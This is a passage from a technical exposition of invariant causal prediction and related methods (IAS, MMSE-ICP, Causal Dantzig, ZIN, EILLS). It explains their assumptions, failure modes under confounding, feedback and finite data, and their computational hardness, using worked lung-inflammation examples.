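Exact cancellation is improbable if the coefficients are random, but near-cancellation is enough to cause trouble in practice. If the noise terms have variance 1 and the coefficient of X2 in the equation for X3 is −0.9 instead of −1, the variance of Y is 2.01 in the undisturbed system and 2 in the other two environments. The empty set is no longer invariant, but detecting the difference would take an enormous amount of data. Some systems, such as thermostats, are also designed to cancel an outside influence,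 so random coefficients are a poor model for them.

Methods that compare only means and variances can miss a direct cause. Let Y = X + ε_Y, and let the second environment multiply X by a random factor with a mean square of 1. The variance of Y does not change, so such a method accepts the empty set and misses X. But the shape of Y's distribution changes, which a comparison of whole distributions would detect.

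### Settling for ancestors

Even with faithfulness, the intersection is often small because different sets of causes can each be invariant. In the earlier chain E → Z → X1 → Y, ICP returns the empty set because {Z} and {X1} are both invariant and have no variable in common. This seems wasteful, since Z and X1 are both causes of Y.

Mogensen and colleagues propose *invariant ancestry search* (IAS), which looks for causes without separating direct from indirect ones. It searches for *minimally invariant* sets, which are invariant sets that stop being invariant if any one feature is removed, and returns their union. In the chain, these sets are {Z} and {X1}, so IAS returns {Z, X1}.

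With faithfulness, every feature that IAS reports is an ancestor of Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause. Suppose an invariant set contains some non-ancestors, and let D be one that does not affect any other feature in the set. If a path from E to Y passes through D and both of its arrows at D point into D, then D is a collider, and removing it from the set can only help to block the path. If an arrow on the path leads out of D, following the arrows from there can never lead to Y, because D is not an ancestor, or to E, because no arrow points into E. The path must therefore reach a collider that D affects. Neither this collider nor anything it affects is in the set, so the path stays blocked without D. The set therefore remains invariant when D is removed, so a minimally invariant set can contain only ancestors.

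The union also always contains ICP's answer and is invariant, whereas ICP's answer may not be. Suppose the environments disturb X1 and X2, both of these affect X3, and the parents of Y are X1 and X3. The sets {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} are minimally invariant. ICP returns {X1}, which is a correct but incomplete list of parents. Predictions from X1 alone would be unstable because the disturbance of X2 still reaches Y through X3. IAS returns all three features, which together give stable predictions. In simulations with random graphs, Mogensen and colleagues found that IAS returned a larger set than ICP for many graphs, particularly when the environments disturbed few variables.

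IAS also returns nothing when the environments have no influence on Y. For environments A and C of the lung example, the empty set is the only minimally invariant set. IAS may also miss parents of Y. If the environments change only the spread of outdoor work W in the example with two causes, {W} is the only minimally invariant set, and neither method returns exposure.

The larger answers from IAS depend on stronger assumptions. IAS needs faithfulness to avoid errors, while ICP needs it only for completeness. In the example where the pollutant disturbs the lung test, {X2} is minimally invariant by coincidence, so IAS reports the test reading as a cause of inflammation while ICP reports no causes. IAS can make the same error with finite data if a statistical test fails to reject a set that is not invariant. It therefore needs a test that reliably detects such sets, whereas ICP's guarantee requires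 only that the test rarely reject the true parents.

### Using prediction error to find the parents

In the chain, {Z} and {X1} are equally stable, but X1 is the better predictor. If the noise terms have variance 1, the error variance is 2 when predicting from Z and 1 when predicting from X1. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) uses this difference to pick out the direct cause.

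Write MMSE(S) for the smallest mean squared error that any rule using the features in S can achieve. If S contains no descendant of Y, then

MMSE(S) ≥ MMSE(PA(Y))

The proof has two steps. First, adding features never increases the smallest achievable error, so MMSE(S ∪ PA(Y)) ≤ MMSE(S). Second, once the parents are known, other non-descendants don't reduce the error further, so MMSE(S ∪ PA(Y)) = MMSE(PA(Y)).

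For the method to work, a set that is missing any parent must also have a strictly larger error. Nguyen and Sabuncu ensure this by assuming that each variable equals a function of its parents plus independent noise, that every mechanism has noise, and that the noise can take arbitrarily large values, as Gaussian noise can. Other variables then can't exactly determine what the missing parent contributes to Y. Like IAS, the method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that nothing in the system affects the environment.

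The inequality does not help with sets that contain effects of Y. In environments A and B, {X1, X2} is invariant and has an error variance of 1/2, half that of the true parent. The method, MMSE-ICP, therefore has to discard such sets before it compares errors. It goes through the sets from smallest to largest, keeps the invariant ones and skips any set that contains one it has already kept. The sets it keeps are the minimally invariant sets, which contain only ancestors of Y, and the method returns the one with the smallest error. This is {X1} both for environments A and B and for the chain.

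MMSE-ICP finds exactly the parents if the environments affect all of them, directly or indirectly, all the tests for invariance give correct results, and no smaller set of parents is invariant. Nguyen and Sabuncu state the result without the last condition, but their proof assumes it, and it does not follow from the others. In the example with outdoor work, a change in the spread of W affects both parents of Y, because W also influences exposure. But {W} is invariant, so the method skips {W, X1} and returns {W}, missing exposure. Even with the extra condition, the result improves on ICP, which needs *every* set that lacks a parent to fail the invariance test.

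There seems to be no easy fix. If the method stopped skipping larger sets, it would find {W, X1} in this example, but it would also choose {X1, X2} in A and B. A failure of faithfulness harms MMSE-ICP more than it harms the other two methods. When the pollutant disturbs the lung test, the error variance is 1 for {X1} and 1/2 for {X2}, so the method returns only the effect.

Researchers have compared all three approaches on the yeast data, which cover 6,170 genes in 160 undisturbed samples and 1,479 samples with one gene deleted. They count a predicted pair of genes as correct if deleting the first moves the activity of the second into the extreme 1% tails of its undisturbed distribution. ICP predicted 8 pairs, of which 6 were correct. IAS, restricted to single genes as candidate sets, predicted 23, of which 7 were correct. FastICP, an approximate version of MMSE-ICP that Nguyen and Sabuncu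 designed for large problems, got 20 of its 30 most confident predictions right. These figures favour fastICP, but they do not test whether it finds *direct* causes, because deleting an indirect cause can change the activity of the second gene too.

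## What happens when the assumptions about the environments or the target fail?

ICP returns only direct causes if PA(Y) is invariant. If PA(Y) is not invariant but some other set of features is, ICP may report a variable that isn't a direct cause. If no set is invariant, ICP reports no causes, so the researcher isn't misled but learns nothing.

ICP reports no causes when no set of variables passes the test for invariance, and also when the environments are so similar that too many sets pass. If no set passes, either at least one assumption is false or the test wrongly rejected the true parents, which should pass when the assumptions hold.

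### A hidden cause of exposure and inflammation

Suppose that poverty harms the lungs directly and also forces people to live in polluted areas, and that nobody recorded it. Write H for poverty, X for exposure, Y for inflammation and N for everything else that affects exposure, and let

X = N + H
Y = X + H

where H ~ N(0, 1) and N ~ N(0, s²) are independent. The true effect of X on Y is 1. The covariance of X and Y is s² + 2 and the variance of X is s² + 1, so the regression coefficient is (s² + 2)/(s² + 1). This is 1.5 in an environment with s² = 1 and 1.2 in one with s² = 4.

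Both values are too high because exposed people tend to be poor, and the regression attributes the direct harm of poverty to exposure. The error is smaller in the second environment, where exposure varies more for other reasons and is a weaker sign of poverty, so the set {X} is not invariant, although X is the only observed cause of Y. The variance of Y rises from 5 to 8, so the empty set isn't invariant either, and ICP returns no causes.

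With one more feature, ICP can give a wrong answer. Let Z be how close each patient lives to a busy road, let X = Z + N + H, and suppose that the environments differ only in the spread of Z. Given Z, inflammation Y equals Z + N + 2H, which has the same distribution in every environment, so {Z} is invariant. The set {Z, X} is also invariant, but {X} and the empty set are not. ICP therefore returns {Z}, which is wrong because Z affects Y only through exposure X.

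Peters and colleagues describe a case with the same pattern and show that the error can't be much worse than this. If faithfulness holds and nothing in the system affects the environment, every feature in the intersection is still a direct or indirect cause of Y, even with hidden confounders. ICP may then return an indirect cause as if it were direct, but it won't return an effect of Y.

A hidden variable that has no direct effect on Y is harmless, even if the environments change it. One that does affect Y directly is also harmless if it is unrelated to the observed parents of Y and no environment changes it or its causes, because it then becomes part of the noise of Y.

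### A weaker condition that allows for confounders

To handle hidden confounders, Peters and colleagues weaken the condition that a set must meet. Ordinary ICP requires the remainder Y − γX to be independent of X and to have the same distribution in every environment. The new condition drops the independence and asks only whether some coefficient γ gives the remainder the same distribution everywhere. In the example with poverty,

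Y − γX = (1 − γ)N + (2 − γ)H

and the variance of this remainder is (1 − γ)²s² + (2 − γ)². It is the same for s² = 1 and s² = 4 only if γ = 1, which is the true effect. The empty set corresponds to γ = 0 and fails, so ICP now returns {X}.

The general argument assumes that Y is a linear function of its observed parents plus a term that depends on H and on noise. If the environment is independent of both, this term has the same distribution in every environment. The set of true parents therefore passes the invariance test, and the intersection of all the sets that pass contains only parents. Peters and colleagues also prove that ICP finds all the parents if Y doesn't affect the features and the second environment adds an independent random disturbance to the features that affects every nonzero linear combination of them. If the coefficients γ are wrong, some of the disturbance remains in Y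 − γX and increases its variance.

A weaker condition lets more sets pass, so it takes more varied environments to find the causes. Ordinary ICP found exposure from environments A and B of the lung example, which differ in the spread of exposure X1 but have equally accurate tests. Under the weaker condition, {X1} passes because Y − X1 has the same distribution in both. But {X2} also passes, because Y − X2 is the test error with its sign reversed, and that has the same distribution in both too. The two sets have no feature in common, so ICP returns nothing until environment C is added, where {X2} fails because the test is less accurate.

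The computation is also harder, because regression no longer gives the right γ and a grid search over its values takes time exponential in the number of features.

### Instrumental variables and the Causal Dantzig

Economists have long used instrumental variables to deal with hidden confounders. An instrumental variable affects the feature but has no direct effect on the target and is unrelated to the confounder. The environment label can serve as the instrument. With two environments, the classical estimate divides the change in average Y by the change in average X. If a second environment raised everyone's exposure by one unit, inflammation would also rise by one unit on average, so the estimate would equal the true effect of 1.

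In the poverty example, however, all the averages are zero, so the ratio is 0/0. Peters and colleagues list two further restrictions on the classical method: Y must not affect the features, and with two environments there can be only one feature. Under the weaker condition, ICP is guaranteed to return only parents without any of these restrictions.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, use covariances instead of averages. At the true coefficient the remainder is H, and the covariance of X with H is 1 in both environments. The covariance of X with Y − γX is 3 − 2γ in the first environment and 6 − 5γ in the second, so setting them equal gives

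γ = (6 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 1

With several features, each feature contributes one such equation and one unknown coefficient. Solving these equations is far quicker than testing every set of features, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider practical only for fewer than about 20. In a simulation with a hidden confounder and 1,000 samples from each of two environments, their method estimated the effects of three features as −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, when the true values were 0, 1 and 0.

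The method requires that environments change the features only by adding disturbances uncorrelated with the original noise, and that all the equations stay the same. Given an undisturbed environment and disturbances that are not redundant, the true coefficients are identifiable if and only if each feature, including the effects of Y, is disturbed in at least one environment. In the lung example, environments A and B don't disturb the test, so both equations reduce to γ1 + γ2 = 1, where γ1 and γ2 are the coefficients of X1 and X2.

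Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that any solution of such equations predicts equally well in new environments that disturb only the same features. For example, the rule "inflammation equals the test reading" works as well in a third population as in A and B if the test is equally accurate there, but it does not identify causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* points out that methods of this kind may select variables that are not causes if the environments vary too little, whereas ICP would return a smaller set.

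### When the environments change the confounder

Both the weaker condition and the Causal Dantzig assume that the environments do not change the confounder. To see what happens when they do, let X = N + hH, where h is the strength of poverty's effect on exposure, and keep Y = X + H. In the first environment, h and the variances of N and H are all 1. The table shows four possible second environments. The true effect of X on Y is 1 in all of them.

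| What changes in the second environment | Regression coefficients | Values of γ that leave the distribution of Y − γX unchanged | Causal Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of N rises to 4 | 3/2 and 6/5 | 1 | 1 |
| h rises to 2 | 3/2 and 7/5 | 1 and 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Variance of H rises to 4 | 3/2 and 9/5 | 2 | 2 |
| Variances of N and H both rise to 4 | 3/2 and 3/2 | none | 3/2 |

Ordinary ICP reports no causes in any of these cases. (In the last row the coefficients agree, but the variance around the prediction rises from 1/2 to 2.)

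In the second row, the weaker condition leaves two possible coefficients. Neither is zero, so ICP correctly identifies X as a cause but can't determine the size of its effect. The Causal Dantzig gives the wrong value, 4/3, because the covariance of X and H has changed. A researcher could detect this error by checking the variance of the remainder, Y − (4/3)X, which falls from 5/9 to 2/9.

The same check would not help in the third row, where both methods give an effect of 2 and the remainder is −N, which is the same in both environments. The error can also make a variable with no effect look like a cause. Suppose exposure has no effect on inflammation and Y = H + U, where U is independent noise. If the variance of H changes between environments, the distribution of Y changes too, but the distribution of Y − X = U − N stays the same. ICP with the weaker condition would therefore report exposure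 as a cause. Ordinary ICP would report no causes, so allowing for confounders creates a risk of error that the ordinary method avoids here.

In *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) study what two environments can reveal about the effect of one feature X on the target Y when there is a hidden confounder. If the researcher knows that only the noise of X has changed, the effect is again a ratio of two differences. If k is the smallest power for which the average of X^k differs between the environments, the effect equals the change in the average of X^(k−1)Y divided by the change in the average of X^k. This is the instrumental-variable estimate for k = 1 and the Causal Dantzig formula for k = 2. Higher values of k work even if the distribution of X differs between the environments only in shape, not in mean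 or variance.

If only the confounder's distribution has changed, the same ratio gives the true effect plus a bias, as in the third row. Kivva and colleagues show how to remove the bias if the feature's noise isn't Gaussian. In the example, 2X − Y equals N, and X equals N + H. We can infer from the higher moments of these two variables that N has the same weight in both, so the bias is 1 and the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1.

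Often the researcher knows only that one thing changed between environments, not which. Under mild extra assumptions, the feature's effect on the target is still identifiable if the change was in how strongly the confounder affects the feature or the target. But a change in the feature's noise looks the same in the data as a change in the confounder's distribution, so in those cases two candidate values for the effect remain. If both the noise and the confounder's distribution changed, the effect is not identifiable from two environments.

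### A change in the target's own mechanism

If an environment changes how Y responds to its causes, the graph has an arrow from E to Y. No set of features can block a direct arrow, so under faithfulness no set is invariant. Suppose hospital D has the same population and test as A but gives its patients a drug that halves the effect of exposure, so Y = X1/2 + N(0, 1). Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in A and 1/2 in D, and regressing Y on X2 alone gives 2/3 in A and 5/9 in D. With both features, the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2 in A but 1/4 and 1/2 in D. The empty set also fails because the variance of Y differs between the hospitals, so ICP reports no causes.

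In simulations, Peters and colleagues disturbed randomly chosen variables, which could include the target. ICP kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5% across 100 set-ups.

With limited data, a set that is almost invariant can cause an error. Suppose inflammation is one unit higher at a second hospital for reasons unrelated to exposure, and the lung test is very accurate, with t² = 0.01. Among patients with the same test reading, average inflammation then differs between the hospitals by only about 0.005, while individual patients deviate from the average by about 0.1. With 200 patients from each hospital, a test for invariance would almost certainly reject {X1} and the empty set but usually accept {X2} and {X1, X2}. ICP would then report the test reading as a cause of inflammation. Including a feature that is almost a copy of the target is therefore risky.

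As a partial safeguard, Peters and colleagues made no claim about a yeast gene unless at least one set of features fitted the data well. They measured fit by a p-value, the probability of seeing differences between environments at least as large as those observed if the set is invariant. The earlier result of 6 correct claims out of 8 required a p-value of at least 0.1 for the best-fitting set. When they lowered this minimum to 0.01, only 9 of 21 claims were correct. If no set is truly invariant, a few may still pass the tests by chance, and their intersection can contain almost any feature. The safeguard wouldn't help with the accurate lung test, though, because {X2} would fit well.

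Sometimes researchers know which environments to leave out. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues excluded the experiments that knocked out the target gene. If the affected environments are unknown but few, researchers can count a set of predictors as invariant if it is invariant after some V environments are left out. The true parents still pass if the target's mechanism changed in at most V environments.

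In an example with four hospitals, A, B, C and D, up to V of them can be left out. With V = 0, no set passes. With V = 1, {X1} passes because it is invariant once D is left out. No other set passes, so ICP correctly returns exposure. With V = 2, the empty set also passes, because Y has the same distribution in A and C, so ICP returns nothing. Setting V too high therefore loses information, and setting it too low can leave ICP with no invariant set.

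An environment that affects Y directly is also invalid as an instrumental variable. According to Peters and colleagues, such an effect usually only makes the invariance approach less informative. But it can produce a false result if the environments change only averages. Suppose that exposure (X) has no effect on inflammation (Y), but both are one unit higher on average at the second hospital. The instrumental-variable estimate is 1, and Y − X has the same distribution at both hospitals, so ICP with the weaker condition wrongly identifies exposure as a cause. Ordinary ICP rejects {X}, because patients with the same exposure have different average inflammation at the two hospitals.

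### Choosing how to divide the data

When researchers make environments by dividing a single dataset, they must not divide it by anything that Y affects. If there are no hidden confounders, they can divide it by any non-descendant of Y, or any function of one, because the Markov condition makes PA(Y) invariant across the resulting groups. If there are hidden confounders, the division must not depend on them either.

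Dividing by an effect of Y can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose that doctors send patients to a specialist clinic more often when the lung test gives a high reading, and a researcher treats the clinic and the general practice as two environments. The graph is

X1 → Y → X2 → E

Among patients with the same exposure, those at the clinic have more inflammation, so {X1} isn't invariant. But once the test reading is known, the place of treatment gives no further information about inflammation, so both {X2} and {X1, X2} are invariant. ICP therefore returns {X2}, which is an effect of Y. The result that ICP can only return direct or indirect causes doesn't apply, because the system affects the environment. If the doctors had judged by symptoms that nobody recorded, no set would be invariant, and ICP would report no causes.

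Merging environments is much less dangerous. If PA(Y) is invariant across ten hospitals, it is also invariant across two groups of five, since mixing populations with the same distribution of Y given its parents doesn't change that distribution. Peters and colleagues point out that ICP's guarantee therefore still holds when environments are merged poorly, although ICP may return a smaller set of variables. In the lung example, a researcher who merged environments B and C and compared the mixture with A would still find {X1} invariant.

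### Inferring environments from pooled data

Often a dataset comes from several environments, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. Some machine-learning methods try to reconstruct the environments, such as EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), by Creager and colleagues. EIIL first trains an ordinary model, uses this model's behaviour to divide the data into environments, and then applies an invariant training method to those environments.

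Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no such method can work in general without further assumptions. Their example has a binary label Y and two binary features, which one can think of as the shape X1 and the colour X2 of a handwritten digit. There are two possible explanations of the data:

- **Shape is the cause.** The label follows the shape and agrees with it 75% of the time. The colour follows the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
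- **Colour is the cause.** The label follows the colour and agrees with it 85% of the time. The shape follows the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the two environments contribute equally, the pooled data are identical under both explanations. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of examples and the colour in 85%, independently of each other, so both agree with it in 63.75%. A researcher who knew which environment each example came from could see which agreement changes. Without that information, any method must make the same choice under both explanations, and that choice will be wrong under at least one of them.

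Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. Pooled data without environment labels amount to a single environment, so this agrees with what we saw earlier, that ICP always returns the empty set in that case.

They also tested this on two datasets of coloured digits, one for each explanation. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives the accuracy on these data.

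| Method | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, without environment labels | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM trained only on the stable feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL does as well as IRM on the first collection, despite having less information, but very badly on the second. According to Lin and colleagues, EIIL needs the ordinary model in its first stage to learn mainly the unstable feature, which happens when the unstable colour is the stronger predictor. In the second collection, colour is stable and is the stronger predictor, so EIIL discards it and relies on shape. Other methods make different assumptions, and some assume, for example, that the unstable features differ more between groups of examples than the causes do. Such assumptions may be reasonable for a particular dataset, but the pooled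 data can't confirm them.

Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, which uses additional information Z about each example, such as when or where it was collected. ZIN learns a function that assigns each example to environments using only Z. It chooses the assignment under which the current predictor looks least stable, while training the predictor to remain stable under that assignment. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on Z for ZIN to find the invariant features.

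Because the division must depend only on Z, we can apply the earlier rule about non-descendants. For example, a satellite picture's location is normally not an effect of what the picture shows. Lin and colleagues also suggest using class labels or human annotations as Z, but these seem riskier because an annotation may depend on the target itself.

### Feedback, measurement error and mixed features

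Feedback between a feature and the target has much the same consequences as a hidden confounder. Suppose that patients with inflamed lungs stay indoors, which lowers their exposure:

X = N − Y/2
Y = X + U

where U has variance 1. These equations describe the state in which the system settles. If the variance of N rises from 1 to 4, the regression coefficient of Y on X rises from 2/5 to 14/17, so {X} is not invariant. The empty set isn't either, and ordinary ICP reports no causes. The covariance of X and Y rises from 2/9 to 14/9 and the variance of X from 5/9 to 17/9, so the Causal Dantzig gives (14/9 − 2/9)/(17/9 − 5/9) = 1, which is the true effect. Both the Causal Dantzig and the weaker condition of Peters and colleagues allow loops through Y.

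Errors in measuring a cause also break its invariance. In the lung example, suppose the recorded exposure contains an independent error with variance 1. The coefficient of inflammation on recorded exposure is then s²/(s² + 1), which is 1/2 in environment A and 4/5 in B. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the Causal Dantzig tolerates such errors if their distribution is the same in every environment. With recorded exposure as the only feature, its covariance with Y and its variance both rise by 3 between A and B, so their ratio gives the correct coefficient of 1. But if hospital B also had worse instruments, with an error variance of 2, the variance would rise by 4 and the estimate would be 3/4. The Causal Dantzig does allow the variance of independent errors in measuring Y to differ between environments.

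All these methods assume that the causes are among the recorded features. Lin and colleagues consider data such as photographs, in which each recorded feature may mix stable and unstable variables. Suppose, for example, that the researcher records only the sum X1 + X2 and the difference X1 − X2, where X1 is exposure and X2 is the test reading. With environments A, B and C, no subset of these two features, including the empty set, is invariant, so ICP returns no causes. Yet adding the two features and halving the result gives X1, which predicts inflammation in the same way in all three environments. ICP misses X1 because it only selects recorded features and doesn't combine them into new ones.

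## Can invariant sets be found from finite data?

The examples so far assumed unlimited data, so a set was either exactly invariant or not. In a sample, the regression coefficients differ slightly between environments even for the true parents, so a researcher needs a test that separates chance differences from real ones. ICP tests every set of features at a chosen level α, often 0.05, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting an invariant set. It then returns Ŝ, the intersection of the sets it did not reject.

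### Two tests for linear models

Peters and colleagues describe two tests. The first, which Chow introduced in 1960, checks whether a rule fitted in some environments predicts equally well in another. To test a set S, the researcher leaves out one environment e, regresses Y on S in all the others, and uses the result to predict Y in e. Let D be the list of the n_e prediction errors and σ̂² the error variance estimated from the other environments. The test statistic is

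DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² n_e)

where the matrix Σ allows for the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. In large samples, this is roughly the average squared error in e divided by the error variance elsewhere. If S is invariant, it should be close to 1, and with Gaussian noise it follows an F distribution, so the researcher can calculate a p-value. Each environment takes its turn as e, and the test rejects S if any p-value is below α divided by the number of environments.

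In the lung example, the test is less accurate in environment C than in A. If S contains both exposure and the test reading, the coefficients from A give an error variance of 5/4 in C, compared with 1/2 in A, so the statistic is about 2.5. With 100 patients from each hospital, a value above about 1.5 is enough to reject S. Applying the coefficients from C to A gives only about 0.85, which is why the test has to be repeated for each environment. For exposure alone, the statistic is about 1 in both directions.

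The second test, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. It is only approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients, but it extends easily to yes-or-no targets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* points out that the test can also miss a change in the coefficients. Suppose a feature has variance 1 in two equally large environments, and the slope of Y on it is 1/2 in one and 3/2 in the other, with the same scatter around the line. The pooled slope is 1, and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both environments, so the test accepts the set.

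### What the test has to get right

If the test rejects the true parents with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ PA(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is that whenever the test accepts PA(Y), PA(Y) is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can contain only variables in PA(Y). ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no multiple-testing correction because only the test of PA(Y) can cause a false claim. Peters and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by taking the union of the intervals from all the accepted sets. The resulting intervals cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

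Accepting a set that is not invariant can remove features from ICP's answer but never adds any. Suppose the variance of inflammation is 2 in environment A and 5 in environment B, so the empty set is not invariant. With only ten patients from each environment, a standard comparison of variances at the 5% level misses the difference about three times in four. ICP then accepts the empty set and reports no causes, although with unlimited data it would report exposure. An empty answer from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the environments are too similar.

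In simulations, other methods recovered the parents more often than ICP but made more false claims. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of 100 set-ups and counted how often each method found exactly the right set. LiNGAM, a method that infers the direction of causation from non-Gaussian noise, did best in 54 set-ups, and ICP did best in 23. ICP kept the probability of a false claim within the intended 5%, but for every other method that probability reached 40% or more in some set-ups.

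### Nonlinear tests and their calibration

If we don't restrict how Y depends on its causes, comparing coefficients isn't enough. One option is to fit a flexible regression and compare its residuals between environments, but this still assumes that the noise is added to a function of the causes.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2018) developed nonlinear versions of ICP. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) describes one of their tests, which uses quantiles. The researcher uses the pooled data to estimate a level that Y exceeds, say, 10% of the time given the features in S. If S is invariant, Y should exceed this level equally often in every environment. For the empty set, the level estimated from environments A and B together is about 2.3. Inflammation exceeds it in about 5% of patients in A and 15% in B, so with enough patients the test rejects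 the empty set.

Patel instead uses kernel methods to represent the whole distribution of Y given the features in S as a mathematical object, one for each environment. The sum of the squared distances between these objects and their average is zero if and only if S is invariant, provided that the environments overlap. When estimated from a sample, this sum is never exactly zero, so the researcher also has to know how large it can be by chance.

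Finding invariant sets from finite data turned out to be difficult. Two natural designs of Patel's test were intended to have a false-rejection rate of 0.05, but their actual rates were 0.493 and 1.000. The design Patel finally chose had a lower rate, though still above 0.05. If the false-rejection rate for the true parents were 0.493, ICP's guarantee would fall from 95% to about 51%, and at 1.000 there would be no guarantee.

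Rejecting invariant sets too often is worse than having low power because it can produce false claims. Suppose the features are exposure and distance from a busy road, and distance affects inflammation only through exposure. Suppose also that the only two invariant sets are exposure alone and both features together. If the test wrongly rejects exposure alone and accepts both features together, ICP falsely reports distance as a direct cause.

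Some of the difficulty is probably unavoidable. Invariance (Y ⊥ E | X_S) is a conditional independence, and Patel notes that no nonparametric test of conditional independence is valid for all distributions. Patel presents invariance as an alternative to such tests, but testing for invariance has the same problem. In Patel's theory, the estimation error shrinks like n^(−b), where n is the size of the smallest environment and b is at most 1/2 and usually less. If b is 1/4, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. It can therefore be practically impossible to distinguish a nearly invariant set from an exactly invariant one.

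### The number of sets

With p features there are 2^p sets to test, which is 8,192 for 13 features and more than a billion for 30. ICP can often stop early, because once it accepts the empty set, or two sets with no feature in common, the intersection is empty regardless of the remaining results. But it has to go through all the sets before it can return a non-empty answer.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. If Y has at most s direct causes, the researcher only needs to test sets of up to s features, and the number of such sets grows like p^s. The researcher can also first select a few promising features with an ordinary regression method and test only sets of these. If the selection contains all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final answer is correct with probability at least 1 − 2α.

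There is probably no fast, general method for finding invariant sets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study a simplified problem with two environments, where the researcher knows all the variances and covariances exactly. The task is to decide whether any set S exists for which the regression of Y on S has the same coefficients in both environments, not all of them zero.

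Gu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP). The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas such as

(v1 or v2 or not v3) and (not v1 or v3 or v4)

in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Gu and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into two covariance matrices with exactly one invariant set for each solution of the formula. Anyone who could find invariant sets quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

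More data would not help, since the problem already assumes that the covariances are known. The problem remains hard when the environments identify the stable coefficients, when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when every set that is not invariant differs greatly between the environments. Finding the best set is also hard in ordinary regression with many irrelevant features, but fast methods such as the lasso still predict reasonably well there. For invariant prediction, Gu and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, the error of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

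NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real datasets may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a method that is fast under a stronger condition, namely that the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which the researcher need not know in advance. The method minimises

average squared error over the environments + γ Σ_j w_k(j) |β_j|

where β_j is the coefficient of feature j. The weight w_k(j) is an upper bound on how much the predictions vary between environments when feature j is included. Unstable features therefore get a large penalty. The number k controls how much computation goes into the weights, and under the stronger condition a small k is enough. Once the weights are known, the minimisation is easy. With γ = 0 the result is ordinary pooled regression, and with a large enough γ it is the causal rule.

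### Choosing one set by optimisation

ICP reports what all the accepted sets have in common. Several newer methods instead try to find the single best invariant set. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, do this for linear prediction rules by minimising

Q(β) = Σ_e E_e[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[(Y − βᵀX) X_j])²

where E_e is the average in environment e. The first term is the total squared error over the environments. Without it, β = 0 would be a solution, since a rule that uses no features has no penalty.

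The second term is a penalty for instability. In ordinary regression, the residual is uncorrelated with every feature in the rule. The expression E_e[(Y − βᵀX) X_j] measures how far this fails for feature j in environment e. The penalty is therefore zero only if β is the best rule for its own features in every environment. The factor 1{β_j ≠ 0} is 1 for features in the rule and 0 for all others, so only features in the rule contribute to the penalty. Without this factor, the causal rule would normally be penalized, because its residual is normally correlated with the effects of Y, which the rule doesn't use.

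For environments A and C of the lung example, EILLS with γ = 0 gives pooled regression, with coefficients of 5/7 for exposure and 2/7 for the test reading. If γ is 2 or more, EILLS selects exposure alone, with a coefficient of 1. ICP would report no causes from the same two environments, because the empty set is also invariant. EILLS selects exposure over the empty set because exposure gives a smaller error.

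With unlimited data and a large enough γ, EILLS finds the causal rule if the coefficients differ between environments whenever the regression includes a feature that is correlated with the noise of Y (averaged over the environments). Two environments can be enough. Fan and colleagues prove that with finite data, the estimation error shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression. These results apply only to the exact minimum of Q, and finding it requires searching all sets of features.

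In the lung example, the conditions that EILLS and ICP need do not imply each other, although Fan and colleagues call theirs, the EILLS condition, weaker. Environments A and B have equally accurate tests, so the rule that uses both features is stable and has half the error of the rule that uses exposure alone. EILLS therefore selects both features, one of which is an effect of Y, while ICP correctly returns exposure. EILLS needs the environments to disturb the effects of Y, whereas ICP normally needs them to disturb the causes.

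EILLS can also go wrong because it only compares coefficients. Adapting an example from Gu and colleagues, let

X1 ~ N(0, 0.4)
Y = X1 + N(0, 0.6)
X2 = cY + N(0, 1)

with c = 1/2 at one hospital and c = 2 at the other. The coefficient of Y on X2 is c/(c² + 1), which is 0.4 in both cases. The error variances are 0.8 and 0.2, a total of 1, while exposure has an error variance of 0.6 at each hospital, a total of 1.2. With a large γ, EILLS therefore chooses the test reading alone. A comparison of the error variances would have ruled it out.

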